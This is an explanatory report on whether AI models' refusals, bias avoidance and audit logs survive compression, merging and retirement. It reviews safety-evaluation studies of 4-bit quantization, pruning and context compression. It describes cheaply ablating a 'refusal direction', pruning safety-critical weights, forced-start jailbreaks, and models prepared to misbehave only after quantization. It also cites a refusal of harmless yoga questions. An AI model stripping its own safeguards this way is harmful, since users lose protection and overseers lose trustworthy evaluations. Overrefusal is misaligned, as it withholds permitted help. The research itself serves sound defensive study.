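# Whether safety constraints and auditability survive when AI models are compressed, merged or retired

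## What is removed when an AI system is simplified, and where its safety rules are kept

Companies that build or run AI systems routinely replace them with cheaper or simpler versions. They shrink a language model to fit on a smaller machine, merge several models into one, cut the text that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) keeps from step to step, or switch off an old version. Engineers mostly check the result for accuracy, the share of test questions it still answers correctly. Accuracy tests don't check whether the system has kept its safety constraints, such as declining harmful requests or following an instruction to ask before deleting anything, or whether logs that somebody may need later are still available.

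A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. The software splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on them with its own weights and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention weights move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) weights transform the numbers at each token separately. The stack outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. Training has two main phases. The first uses huge amounts of text to produce a base model that can continue any text. The second is shorter, includes safety training, and produces a chat model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

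### Six ways of making a system simpler

Quantization, pruning and distillation are the most common ways to compress a model, according to the survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026).

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits, the software rounds each weight to the nearest of only 16 values, and the file shrinks to roughly 3.5 gigabytes. The smaller model needs less memory, so it can run on cheaper hardware and reply faster. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes quantization as part of the default route for models that people run on their own machines or on a tight budget. There are several quantization methods, each available at several precisions. A copy made with one method at one precision is called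 a build, and a popular model can have dozens of them.

Pruning deletes weights, or whole parts of a model, that contribute little to its measured performance. Wanda, a widely used method, runs sample text through the model, multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of the signals that reach it, and sets the weights with the lowest products to zero (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*). In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts, an operator can delete entire experts. Pruning saves memory and computation but can reduce performance. In *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, Wanda pruning left Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B with 83.66% of its original score on knowledge questions but only 40.15% of its score on reasoning,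 while quantization kept more than 97% of the knowledge score.

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written replies or, as *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes, from "softened" outputs, the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the possible answers. Operators like distillation because the student often outperforms a model of the same size trained from scratch. However, the student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, so it can learn only the behaviour that appears in the training examples. A set of solved mathematics problems, for example, would not teach it to refuse a request.

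Model merging combines the weights of several models into one without further training, in the simplest case by averaging them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the economic reason: running three specialised models side by side costs three times as much as running one, and a merged model costs the same as any single one of its parents. They also explain why averaging millions of numbers yields anything usable. If two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ started from the same base model, then

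$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{avg}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

where 𝓛 is the loss (the error on some body of text) and L caps how sharply the loss can curve. Models with a common origin lie close together, so the right-hand side is small. Models trained separately can hold the same function in different positions, and their average mixes unrelated things. The formula speaks only of the loss that somebody chose to measure. A small error on ordinary text implies nothing about refusals.

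Context compaction shortens the context, the text a model receives at each step, without changing the model's weights. The context includes the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. It has a maximum length, and every token in it adds expense and processing time. When an agent's history grows too long, the software has a model write a short summary and drops the rest.

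Finally, retirement takes a model version out of service. Operators do this because each version they offer ties up hardware and staff. They send users and programs to a successor, and may archive the old weights or delete them.

### Where a constraint can sit

Safety training puts refusal into the model's weights. A constraint can also be a sentence in the context, either in the system prompt (text the operator places before the conversation) or in something the user wrote, such as "show me every e-mail before you send it". Or it can be part of the software around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or replies, a permission that keeps an agent out of a folder, or code that logs each action. The logs themselves are kept in an archive with test results and copies of earlier models. Auditability depends on this archive. It is the ability of an overseer to establish afterwards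 what a system did, which version did it, and whether anyone can test that version again.

Safety rules in a system prompt can partly make up for the loss of trained refusal in a model's weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) disabled refusal in several open chat models by editing their weights. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its usual system prompt, which spells out safety guidelines, and to 79.9% without it. The edited Qwen 7B, whose system prompt is minimal, gave harmful answers to 79.2% with the prompt and 74.8% without it. The researchers doubt that the prompts' wording alone explains the difference between the models, since model families may also differ in how they respond to system prompts.

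The six operations touch these places unevenly.

| Operation | What it changes directly | What follows elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Weights: rounds them | The original's test results no longer describe the build in use |
| Pruning | Weights: deletes some of them, or whole layers or experts | The model may follow instructions in the context less reliably |
| Distillation | Weights: puts a new, smaller set in place | The same, and the teacher's safety tests do not cover the student |
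| Merging | Weights: blends several sets | Each parent has a test history, the blend has none |
| Context compaction | Instructions: puts a summary in place of the original wording | Part of the history disappears unless a log keeps it |
| Retirement | Archived versions: the old model leaves service | Prompts, filters and permissions written for the old model now surround a different one |

None of the six methods changes the surrounding software, but the filters in that software are not included with the weights. Someone who downloads a 4-bit build and runs it on a laptop gets the trained refusals, which rounding may have altered, but none of the provider's filters or logs.

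### What researchers know about refusal in the weights

The edit by Arditi and colleagues rests on a simple measurement. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, recorded the residual stream at the tokens just before the reply, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. Out of the candidates from different layers and positions they kept the single most effective difference, r, which one can picture as an arrow in the space of the model's internal activity. Then they removed whatever part of the activity x pointed along that arrow (r̂ is r scaled to length one):

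$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

Removing the arrow sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests across 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion weights. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Making the removal permanent in the weights of a 70-billion-weight model cost less than $5 of computing. The removal hardly changed scores on general knowledge, science and arithmetic tests, except in two of the models, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

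Later studies complicate this account. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of requests beyond a model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, but pushing activity along any of them raised refusal by about the same amount. Removing the safety direction left 30–50% of the non-safety refusals in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, cites work that separates a model's signal that a request is harmful from its signal to refuse. The harm signal can survive while the refusal signal weakens.

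The clearest evidence that refusal depends on an internal signal, as well as on stored weights, comes from a case where the chat model's weights are unchanged. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) passed whole requests through an encoder, a separate network that compresses text into a few vectors, and gave the chat model only these vectors. (In compaction, by contrast, the summary is ordinary text.) Refusal of harmful requests fell from 96.15% to 36.54% in Llama 3.1 8B with one encoder, and from 97.44% to 85.9% in Llama-2 7B with another. In the two models whose internal activity they examined, the component along the refusal direction dropped from positive to negative. When they added a refusal signal back into the vectors, refusals returned to near their old level, so the chat model could still refuse but had not been receiving the signal that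 leads it to do so. The set-up is harsher than normal practice, which usually compresses long documents and leaves the user's question as text. The automatic judge also classed each reply only as a refusal or not, so a muddled answer to a garbled request would count as a lost refusal.

Refusal also depends mostly on the first few tokens of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that chat models differ most from their base models in the first few tokens after a harmful request. Llama-2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When the researchers forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to begin with such a phrase, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Forcing a chat model to start with the opening tokens of a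 harmful answer raised its rate from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues attribute this to training, because people who write example replies do not begin to explain a crime and then stop, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would have written after a harmful opening. A different training method may reduce this dependence on the opening tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method at positions 20 to 100 of the reply.

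The location of the relevant weights within the stack is less settled. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a twin without that training, then counted how many refusals this restored on 100 harmful prompts that the trained model refused and the twin answered. Copying all the MLP weights restored 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored 8. Layers 8 to 11 were the most effective block of four, and a step-by-step search picked that block first in all six of its runs. Alone, though, it restored only 13 of the 100 refusals, and at most 2 of 30 in a second pair of models. Copying six blocks together restored 64, slightly more than the 61 from copying all seven. In these two pairs of small models, refusal depends somewhat more on the middle layers, but the results don't identify a precise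 location.

### Why refusal can fall while accuracy holds

Wei and colleagues searched Llama-2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but hardly at all for anything else. These made up about 3% of the total. Deleting them raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 0 to over 90% and left general ability mostly intact. Such weights are selected to score low on ordinary text, so a pruning tool that judges weights on ordinary text is likely to remove them, and an accuracy test on similar text will not detect the loss.

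In the same study, deleting the weights that mattered least for safety made the models slightly harder to misuse. Quantization instead rounds the weights, which adds a small error to nearly all of them, and these errors can either weaken or strengthen safety. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), a paper on comparing danger recognition across precisions, quantization usually harms safety but sometimes strengthens refusal by accident.

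For now, the only way to learn what a simplification did to refusal is to send the simplified model harmful requests and read the replies. Close calls between refusing and complying might explain the mixed results, but nobody has shown this. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that compression mainly changes answers where the best option had only a small lead in probability over the next. If the first word of a reply settles whether it is a refusal, a model in which "I cannot" barely beats "Sure" should lose refusals more easily than one with a wide gap. Kadadekar measured how much quantization shifted the uncertainty at the first token, and the shift did not distinguish the builds that had lost refusals from the rest. The refusal direction was no better as a warning, because it stayed almost parallel to the original's in every quantized build he probed,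 including builds where refusal had collapsed. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports a build whose activity moved further along the refusal direction in a setting where its behaviour did not change than in one where it did.

### Counting what changed

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Qi and colleagues call it the harmfulness rate when nobody is trying to trick the model and the attack success rate when somebody is. Wei and colleagues, like many others, use "attack success rate" for both. Wei and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which takes little compute but miscounts replies that contain no such phrase and still give no harmful information. Most researchers now use a second model, called a judge, to label each reply as a refusal or as compliance. Kadadekar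 had two judges label the same 11,470 replies, and they agreed on 89.9%. Swapping one judge for the other overturned none of the cases where he had found a hidden loss of refusal.

A rate can also stay level while the behaviour underneath it changes. Dutta and colleagues saw this with accuracy: compressed models scored within about two points of the originals, yet up to 13.6% of answers had switched between right and wrong. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit computation, therefore counts the answers that quantization spoils and the answers that it repairs separately, because the change in accuracy is only the difference between the two. A paired comparison does the same for refusals. The tester runs the same prompts on the original model and on the simplified model and counts the replies that change in each direction. Take ten harmful requests:

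| | Simplified model refuses | Simplified model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model refuses | 6 | 2 |
| Original model answers | 2 | 0 |

The original and simplified models each answer two of the ten requests, so the harmful compliance rate is 20% for both. But four replies have changed, because the simplified model answers two requests that the original refused and refuses the two that the original answered. Ten prompts are far too few to separate a real shift from chance, but the same comparison can be made with a thousand. If the two new answers explain how to make a poison and the two new refusals concern parking fines, the simplified model is less safe even though its rate is the same.

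## Four-bit copies of chat models and whether they still refuse

Chat models that people run on their own phones and laptops are usually 4-bit builds. A third party often makes the build with a single command, but the developer's safety tests ran on the original model. Three studies from 2026 checked whether such builds still refuse harmful requests, and their results appear to conflict. Kadadekar found builds whose refusal rate had dropped by up to 68 percentage points while the quality of their answers held up. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found one model that became easier to lead into a harmful reply and another that became harder to trick. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that 4-bit rounding left seven of nine models at least as safe as before.

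### Good quality scores and lost refusals

Kadadekar tested whether a build that answers well also refuses well, as operators assume when they check a build's safety only if its quality looks doubtful. He took six open models with between one and seven billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, and compared 51 combinations of model and precision. Six of these were baselines, each the 16-bit original or, where he had none, the most precise copy available. Of the other 45, 34 were in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. GGUF builds come in several precisions with names like Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, in which the digit gives the rough number of bits per weight. The remaining 11 were 4-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that run sample text through the model to decide how to round its weights.

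Each combination answered 468 safety prompts and 735 quality prompts, which included summaries, questions and code. Kadadekar scored quality with automatic measures of how closely a reply matches a reference answer and how coherent it is. The safety prompts included plainly harmful requests, harmful requests disguised to get past a refusal (jailbreaks), questions that invite common falsehoods and questions that invite stereotypes. He classed a build as a "hidden danger" when its quality fell by no more than 2 points against the baseline and its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met the rule. A tenth, the Q2_K build of Mistral 7B, narrowly missed because its quality fell by 2.12 points.

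| Model | Build | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
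| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B would have passed a quality check despite losing safety, because its quality score went up. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost both quality and safety, so any quality test would have caught them. Choosing a better quality measure would not let an operator rely on quality checks to detect lost safety. Kadadekar paired his quality measures with his safety measures in 36 ways, and in every pairing the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

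The GGUF builds did much better down to about 4 bits. In all six models, the Q4_K_M build's refusal rate, as scored by the judge model, changed by at most 2.73 points. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six builds after his other safety checks and advises against blanket approval of the format. The hidden dangers appear at Q3_K_S and Q2_K.

The size of these losses depends on how refusals are counted. The table gives Kadadekar's direct measure. By his judge's labels, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, which are still very large. The largest disagreement was on the Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B, where a search for stock refusal phrases and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart.

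### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Kadadekar also looked for a cheap early warning, and he found one in the wording of the refusals. A well-trained chat model tends to open nearly all of them with the same few words. Builds that had lost refusals also worded the remaining ones less uniformly and at greater length. His screen measures four features of a build's refusals: the share that begin with the most common opening, the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals, how evenly the refusals spread over those openings, and their average length. It then adds up how far each feature has drifted from the baseline:

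$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i(\Delta f_i)$$

Here Δf is the change in a feature, φ rescales the size of that change to between 0 and 1, and the weight w is larger for features that tracked the loss of refusal more closely. In the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by about 34 percentage points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. The build scored 0.43, and Kadadekar treats scores of 0.40 or more as high risk.

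With a cutoff of 0.10, the screen classified 23 of the 45 builds as low-risk and flagged all ten builds in the table above for a full safety test. Used alone, the best feature, the number of different openings, caught nine of the ten, and the change in the refusal rate caught eight.

This result calls for caution because Kadadekar derived the weights and the cutoff from the same 45 builds on which he reports success. The result held when he left out each build in turn and recomputed the weights from the others, but he had already chosen the four features and the cutoff using all the builds. Ten catches out of ten are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. And since the formula uses the size of each change but ignores its direction, a build that has become stricter could also score high. He recommends recalibrating the screen before using it on larger models or with a different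 judge. The screen still needs the build's replies to harmful requests, so it mainly saves the work of judging them.

A probe of the model's internal activity would avoid even that, but none of the four that Kadadekar tried on 17 originals and 4-bit builds picked out the dangerous ones. The previous section described how two of them, first-token uncertainty and the refusal direction, failed as warnings. The third, shifts in the model's general confidence, was no more useful. For the fourth, which came closest, Kadadekar took the 5% of neurons in each examined layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and found that rounding disturbed them 1.39 times as much as the other neurons. But the ratio was about the same in builds that still refused as in builds that did not. The probe therefore shows that quantization in general disturbs harm-related neurons more than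 others, but an operator can't use it to identify which builds have stopped refusing. With only 17 cases, Kadadekar could also have missed a weak relationship.

### Separating a real shift from chance

A 4-bit copy of a model might refuse less often because of its particular rounding errors, or because any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Kaya designed a study of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B to distinguish these explanations, and wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them.

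Kaya first measured how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. If the software always picks the most probable next token, the same weights should give the same reply every time, and they did in reruns of 100 prompts on two of the original models. Kaya then made 8-bit builds, which predict ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. Even so, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the 8-bit replies matched the original's token for token in the three models, because one different early token changes the rest of the reply. The judge changed its verdict on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but these changes cancelled out, and the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points in any model, which is within chance.

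A prompt that the original refused and the build answered is weak evidence by itself, because a harmless 8-bit copy also produces plenty of those. Kaya therefore counted only a net shift in the refusal rate as a 4-bit effect, and compared it with the 8-bit build's shift.

Kaya tested the models in two settings. With a "forced start", the software wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued it. With a "free start", the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote each reply from the beginning.

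In the forced start, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, against 18.0% for the original. The 6.2-point difference comes from 68 requests on which only the 4-bit build gave a harmful reply and 33 on which only the original did. Kaya also labelled 800 replies from the three models by hand, without seeing which build had written them. By these labels the difference was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The two estimates differ mostly because of replies that the software cut off after 128 tokens. Many of these opened with a kind of disclaimer and had only begun to comply. The judge tended to call a reply harmful only if the harmful content had appeared, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly started to deliver it. The 4-bit build did worse by both measures, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

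Llama-3.2-3B moved the other way, and in the other setting. The original complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding. The 8-bit build changed by only 1.3 points. The drop doesn't clearly make the 4-bit build safer, because that build also refused more of Kaya's harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks (15.2%, against 9.5% for the original). Its refusal rate on ordinary harmless requests stayed the same, so it seems to have become more sensitive to the style of a request. Kaya did not preregister this test, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

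The two models shifted in different settings, and Qwen3-4B did not shift significantly in either. Its 4-bit build had looked 10 points more compliant on the first 200 jailbreak prompts Kaya tried. On the 400 fresh prompts the difference was 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Shuffled, mirrored and scaled errors

The rounding error of a weight is the difference between its rounded and its original value. If the original weight is 0.137 and the 4-bit format stores 0.125, the error is −0.012. Call the whole table of such errors E and the original weights W. The 4-bit build is then W + E, and Kaya could construct other models of the form

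$$W' = W + aE$$

With a = 1 this is the 4-bit build. With a = −1 every error changes sign, so the weight in the example becomes 0.149. Kaya also built versions with half and twice the error, three versions that shuffled the errors among neighbouring weights, and three that replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. If any disturbance of that size were enough to push Qwen2.5-3B towards harmful replies, the shuffled and random versions would too.

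| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start: change in harmful replies (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start: change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

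The six shuffled and random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, both close to zero. The effect of the real error grew roughly in proportion to its size, and the estimate changed sign when Kaya mirrored the error. So each shift depended on the specific pattern of rounding errors in that build.

The evidence is cleaner for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. The three shuffled versions of Llama averaged about half of the real shift, so part of its drop may come from the mix of error sizes rather than from where each error falls. Neither mirrored build differed significantly from the original on its own, though each differed clearly from the real 4-bit build. Six random draws per model give only a rough picture of what random disturbances can do.

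The half-size error in Llama-3.2-3B barely changed how well the model predicts ordinary text (by 0.005, compared with 0.038 for the full 4-bit error), and Kaya doubts that a standard check would notice it. Yet compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points. By contrast, a format called MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's text prediction more than any other working build did, but did not change its forced-start behaviour.

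Other 4-bit methods introduce different errors into the same model. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B (+1.0). The Q4_K_M builds shifted neither model. Their slightly higher precision does not explain this, because another build of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5 bits per weight shifted by 4.1 points.

### How the three results fit together

Prasad and Pal ran the largest of the three experiments by number of replies. They tested nine models from six families at three precisions: the 16-bit original, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable token, from 0 (never) to 1.0. This gave 161 configurations and about 322,000 replies, which six judge models labelled together. The attack success rate at 4 bits stayed level or fell in seven of the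 nine models. SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest safety at 16 bits, clearly got worse, and the share of harmful prompts it answered rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

| Study | Models | 4-bit builds | Measure | Result at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | 6, up to 7B | Q4_K_M, AWQ, GPTQ | Refusal of harmful requests | Q4_K_M nearly unchanged; 7 of 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds lost 12 points or more with quality intact |
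| Kaya | 3, up to 4B | Several, mainly simple rounding | Content of replies to forced starts and jailbreaks | One model worse, one stricter, one without a clear shift |
| Prasad and Pal | 9 | AWQ | Attack success rate | 7 of 9 level or better; one much worse |

Kaya's experiments suggest one reason for the disagreement. The shift may depend on the exact rounding errors, which vary with the software and sample text, so two builds with the same label could behave differently. Kadadekar and Kaya both tested AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B, but they used different rounding software. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds refused 23 and 21 points less often than the baseline. Kaya's AWQ build did not shift, and the GPTQ build complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often.

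Software differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points, since none of Kaya's shuffled or random errors moved Llama-3.2-3B by more than 7.3 points. The prompts and scoring may also have contributed. Kadadekar sent plainly harmful requests and counted refusals, while Kaya sent jailbreaks and had the judge decide whether the reply did what the prompt asked. A rambling reply that neither refuses nor helps could therefore count as a lost refusal in Kadadekar's study and as harmless in Kaya's. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has run both sets of builds on the same prompts.

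The strength of the original's safety training may matter too. SmolLM3-3B began with the weakest safety in its group and lost the most, and Kadadekar's largest losses were in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model he tested. Kaya cites work by Razan and Shivam, who found that rounding broke the refusals a model held most weakly at full precision. That fits the idea that borderline refusals are lost first. But differences between the models explain at most part of why Kadadekar's AWQ builds did much worse as a group than Prasad and Pal's.

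Despite their different headline results, Kadadekar and Kaya both found little change in 8-bit builds and no large change in Q4_K_M. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise testing each build against its original. Kaya also cites an audit of 66 quantized builds in which no method was consistently safest.

Temperature also makes refusals vary. Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0 in vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed little. Rounding and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and 18–28% of the prompts were refused under some settings and answered under others. The study did not compare these models with quantized copies,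 but an auditor who makes that comparison and runs each prompt only once on each version can mistake this variation for an effect of rounding.

All three studies used models as judges, and the only human labels are Kaya's own. Kadadekar and Kaya each worked alone, on models of at most seven billion weights and mostly with single English prompts. Evidence on larger models comes from a related form of rounding, in which operators use fewer bits to store the key–value cache, a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, tested this on 11 models of 3.8 to 72 billion weights and found no precision that was safe for every model. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its text prediction hardly changed. Attackers can also prepare a model that passes its tests at full precision but misbehaves once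 a user quantizes it.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

A compressed model can also keep refusing harmful requests and still produce output that a refusal test doesn't check for. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) mainly tested Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model than any in the three studies above, at precisions from 16 bits down to about 1.1 bits per weight. The model refused between 97.7% and 98.4% of harmful requests at every precision. Its score also stayed near 97% on a multiple-choice bias test, in which the correct answer is that the question gives no basis for choosing between two groups.

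Ferrara then gave the quantized versions 320 open-ended prompts in eight languages. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), an essay about the same work, includes one example from a landlord whose late-paying tenants include students and middle-aged people. The prompt doesn't ask for a generalisation about either group. A judge model from a different family, Claude Sonnet-5, found stereotypes in 23.8% of the answers at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit. In one Russian answer, the 1-bit version claimed that studies show that women have more developed emotional intelligence on average.

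Ferrara stresses that these results depend heavily on the judge. His first judge, Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the same family as the model under test, found stereotypes in only 4.2%, 5.3% and 7.8% of the answers, rising with compression. Claude Sonnet-5 found a high rate that stayed roughly flat. On a smaller set of answers, Claude Sonnet-5 and a third judge, Gemini-2.5-pro, agreed on 85% of items, and the Qwen judge's labels were uncorrelated with both. Ferrara therefore treats the rise with compression as provisional and claims only that open-ended answers contain stereotypes that the standard tests miss.

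He also did not run the open-ended prompts on the 16-bit original, so his figures cannot show whether quantization added any stereotypes. They do not support his conclusion that a quantized model reaches users "markedly more biased". A second set of prompts provides better evidence. On these, the rate of biased text was higher for the 2-bit version than for the 4-bit version of the same model under both judges, rising from 13.5% to 23.0% according to Claude Sonnet-5. However, that comparison also leaves out the 16-bit original.

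Multiple-choice tests sometimes detect the problem. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) found that three models chose "unknown" less often, and the stereotyped answer more often, with each step down in precision. At 3 bits, Mistral-7B picked the stereotype more often than random guessing would. Qwen2.5 stayed well below the random-guessing rate at every precision, which may help explain why Ferrara's Qwen model did so well on this kind of test.

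Ferrara offers a mathematical account of why some behaviours survive rounding and others do not. Let m be the margin by which the model favours the harmless continuation over the stereotyped one, and σ(b) the typical size of the disturbance that b-bit rounding causes. The share of answers that end up stereotyped is

$$R(b)=\int \rho(m)\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma(b)}\right)dm,\qquad \sigma(b)\propto 2^{-b}$$

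where ρ describes how the margins are spread over prompts and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each bit removed doubles σ. A margin of four times σ gives a flip about 0.003% of the time. Remove one bit and the margin is only twice σ, with a flip in 2.3% of cases; remove another and it is 16%. A margin of 32 times σ would still be eight times σ after the same two steps, and practically nothing would flip. Ferrara's proposal is that training gives refusals wide margins, because developers train for them directly, and gives the avoidance of stereotypes narrow ones.

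He says his data are consistent with this but don't prove it. It also fits poorly with the other studies. Refusals clearly had narrow margins in some of Kadadekar's small models. In Ferrara's formula, an error and its mirror image do the same damage on average, but Kaya's mirrored errors pushed answers the opposite way from the real ones. The formula may describe how many answers flip better than which way they flip.

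Asking the model to reason before answering roughly halved the rate of stereotypes in the Qwen model, according to the Qwen judge, and made almost no difference in Gemma-4-31B. Ferrara also measured how many bits per weight each build uses. The version of Qwen3.6-27B labeled 4-bit uses 5.2 and the one labeled 2-bit uses 2.8, because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. The labels therefore overstate the compression, although his essay says they understate it. He wants safety evaluations to state the precision of the copy tested, because rules that rely on an evaluation otherwise provide little information about the copy people receive.

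### Restoring refusal after rounding

Some of the lost refusals can be trained back. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) send the same prompts to the original and the quantized model. They treat the original's reply as the better of the two, so they need no human labelling. Then they train the quantized model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other.

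The method trains only the weights that matter most for safety, to preserve the model's general abilities. It ranks the weights by multiplying each one by the gradient of the loss, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would affect the model's replies to a set of prompts. It repeats the ranking as training goes on, then rounds the corrections to the same low precision as the rest of the model.

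Before the repair, attacks succeeded 42.2% of the time on a 4-bit build of Llama-2 7B Chat, compared with 0.3% on the original model. Updating every weight lowered the rate to 1.6% in 2.1 hours on a graphics processor. Updating only the top 60% of weights lowered it to 1.8% in 1.2 hours, and updating the top 20% lowered it to 13.9% in half an hour. The repair was less complete at 2 bits, where the rate was 12.4%, compared with 37% to 82% for the four methods without it.

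For AWQ, Chen and colleagues used a simpler variant with no training. They kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4, which makes the file larger than a plain 4-bit build. They tested this repaired build under unusual sampling settings that make even the original model answer many harmful requests. In the setting where AWQ did worst, the original answered 25.1% of harmful requests, the plain AWQ build 42.4% and the repaired build 25.0%. On a test of conversation, the repaired build scored 6.52 and the original 6.65. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) follows a similar idea and includes safety tests in English, Korean and Arabic.

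Chen and colleagues tested only two chat models, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, both now old. Three of the four methods they compared also train the model further while quantizing it, so the losses they report combine the effects of rounding and extra training. Their conversation scores do not show whether a repaired model has begun to refuse harmless requests. The repair trains the model to match the original's replies, so it also copies the original's faults. Where the original answers a harmful request, the training has no refusal to copy.

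## Deleted knowledge that returns after four-bit rounding

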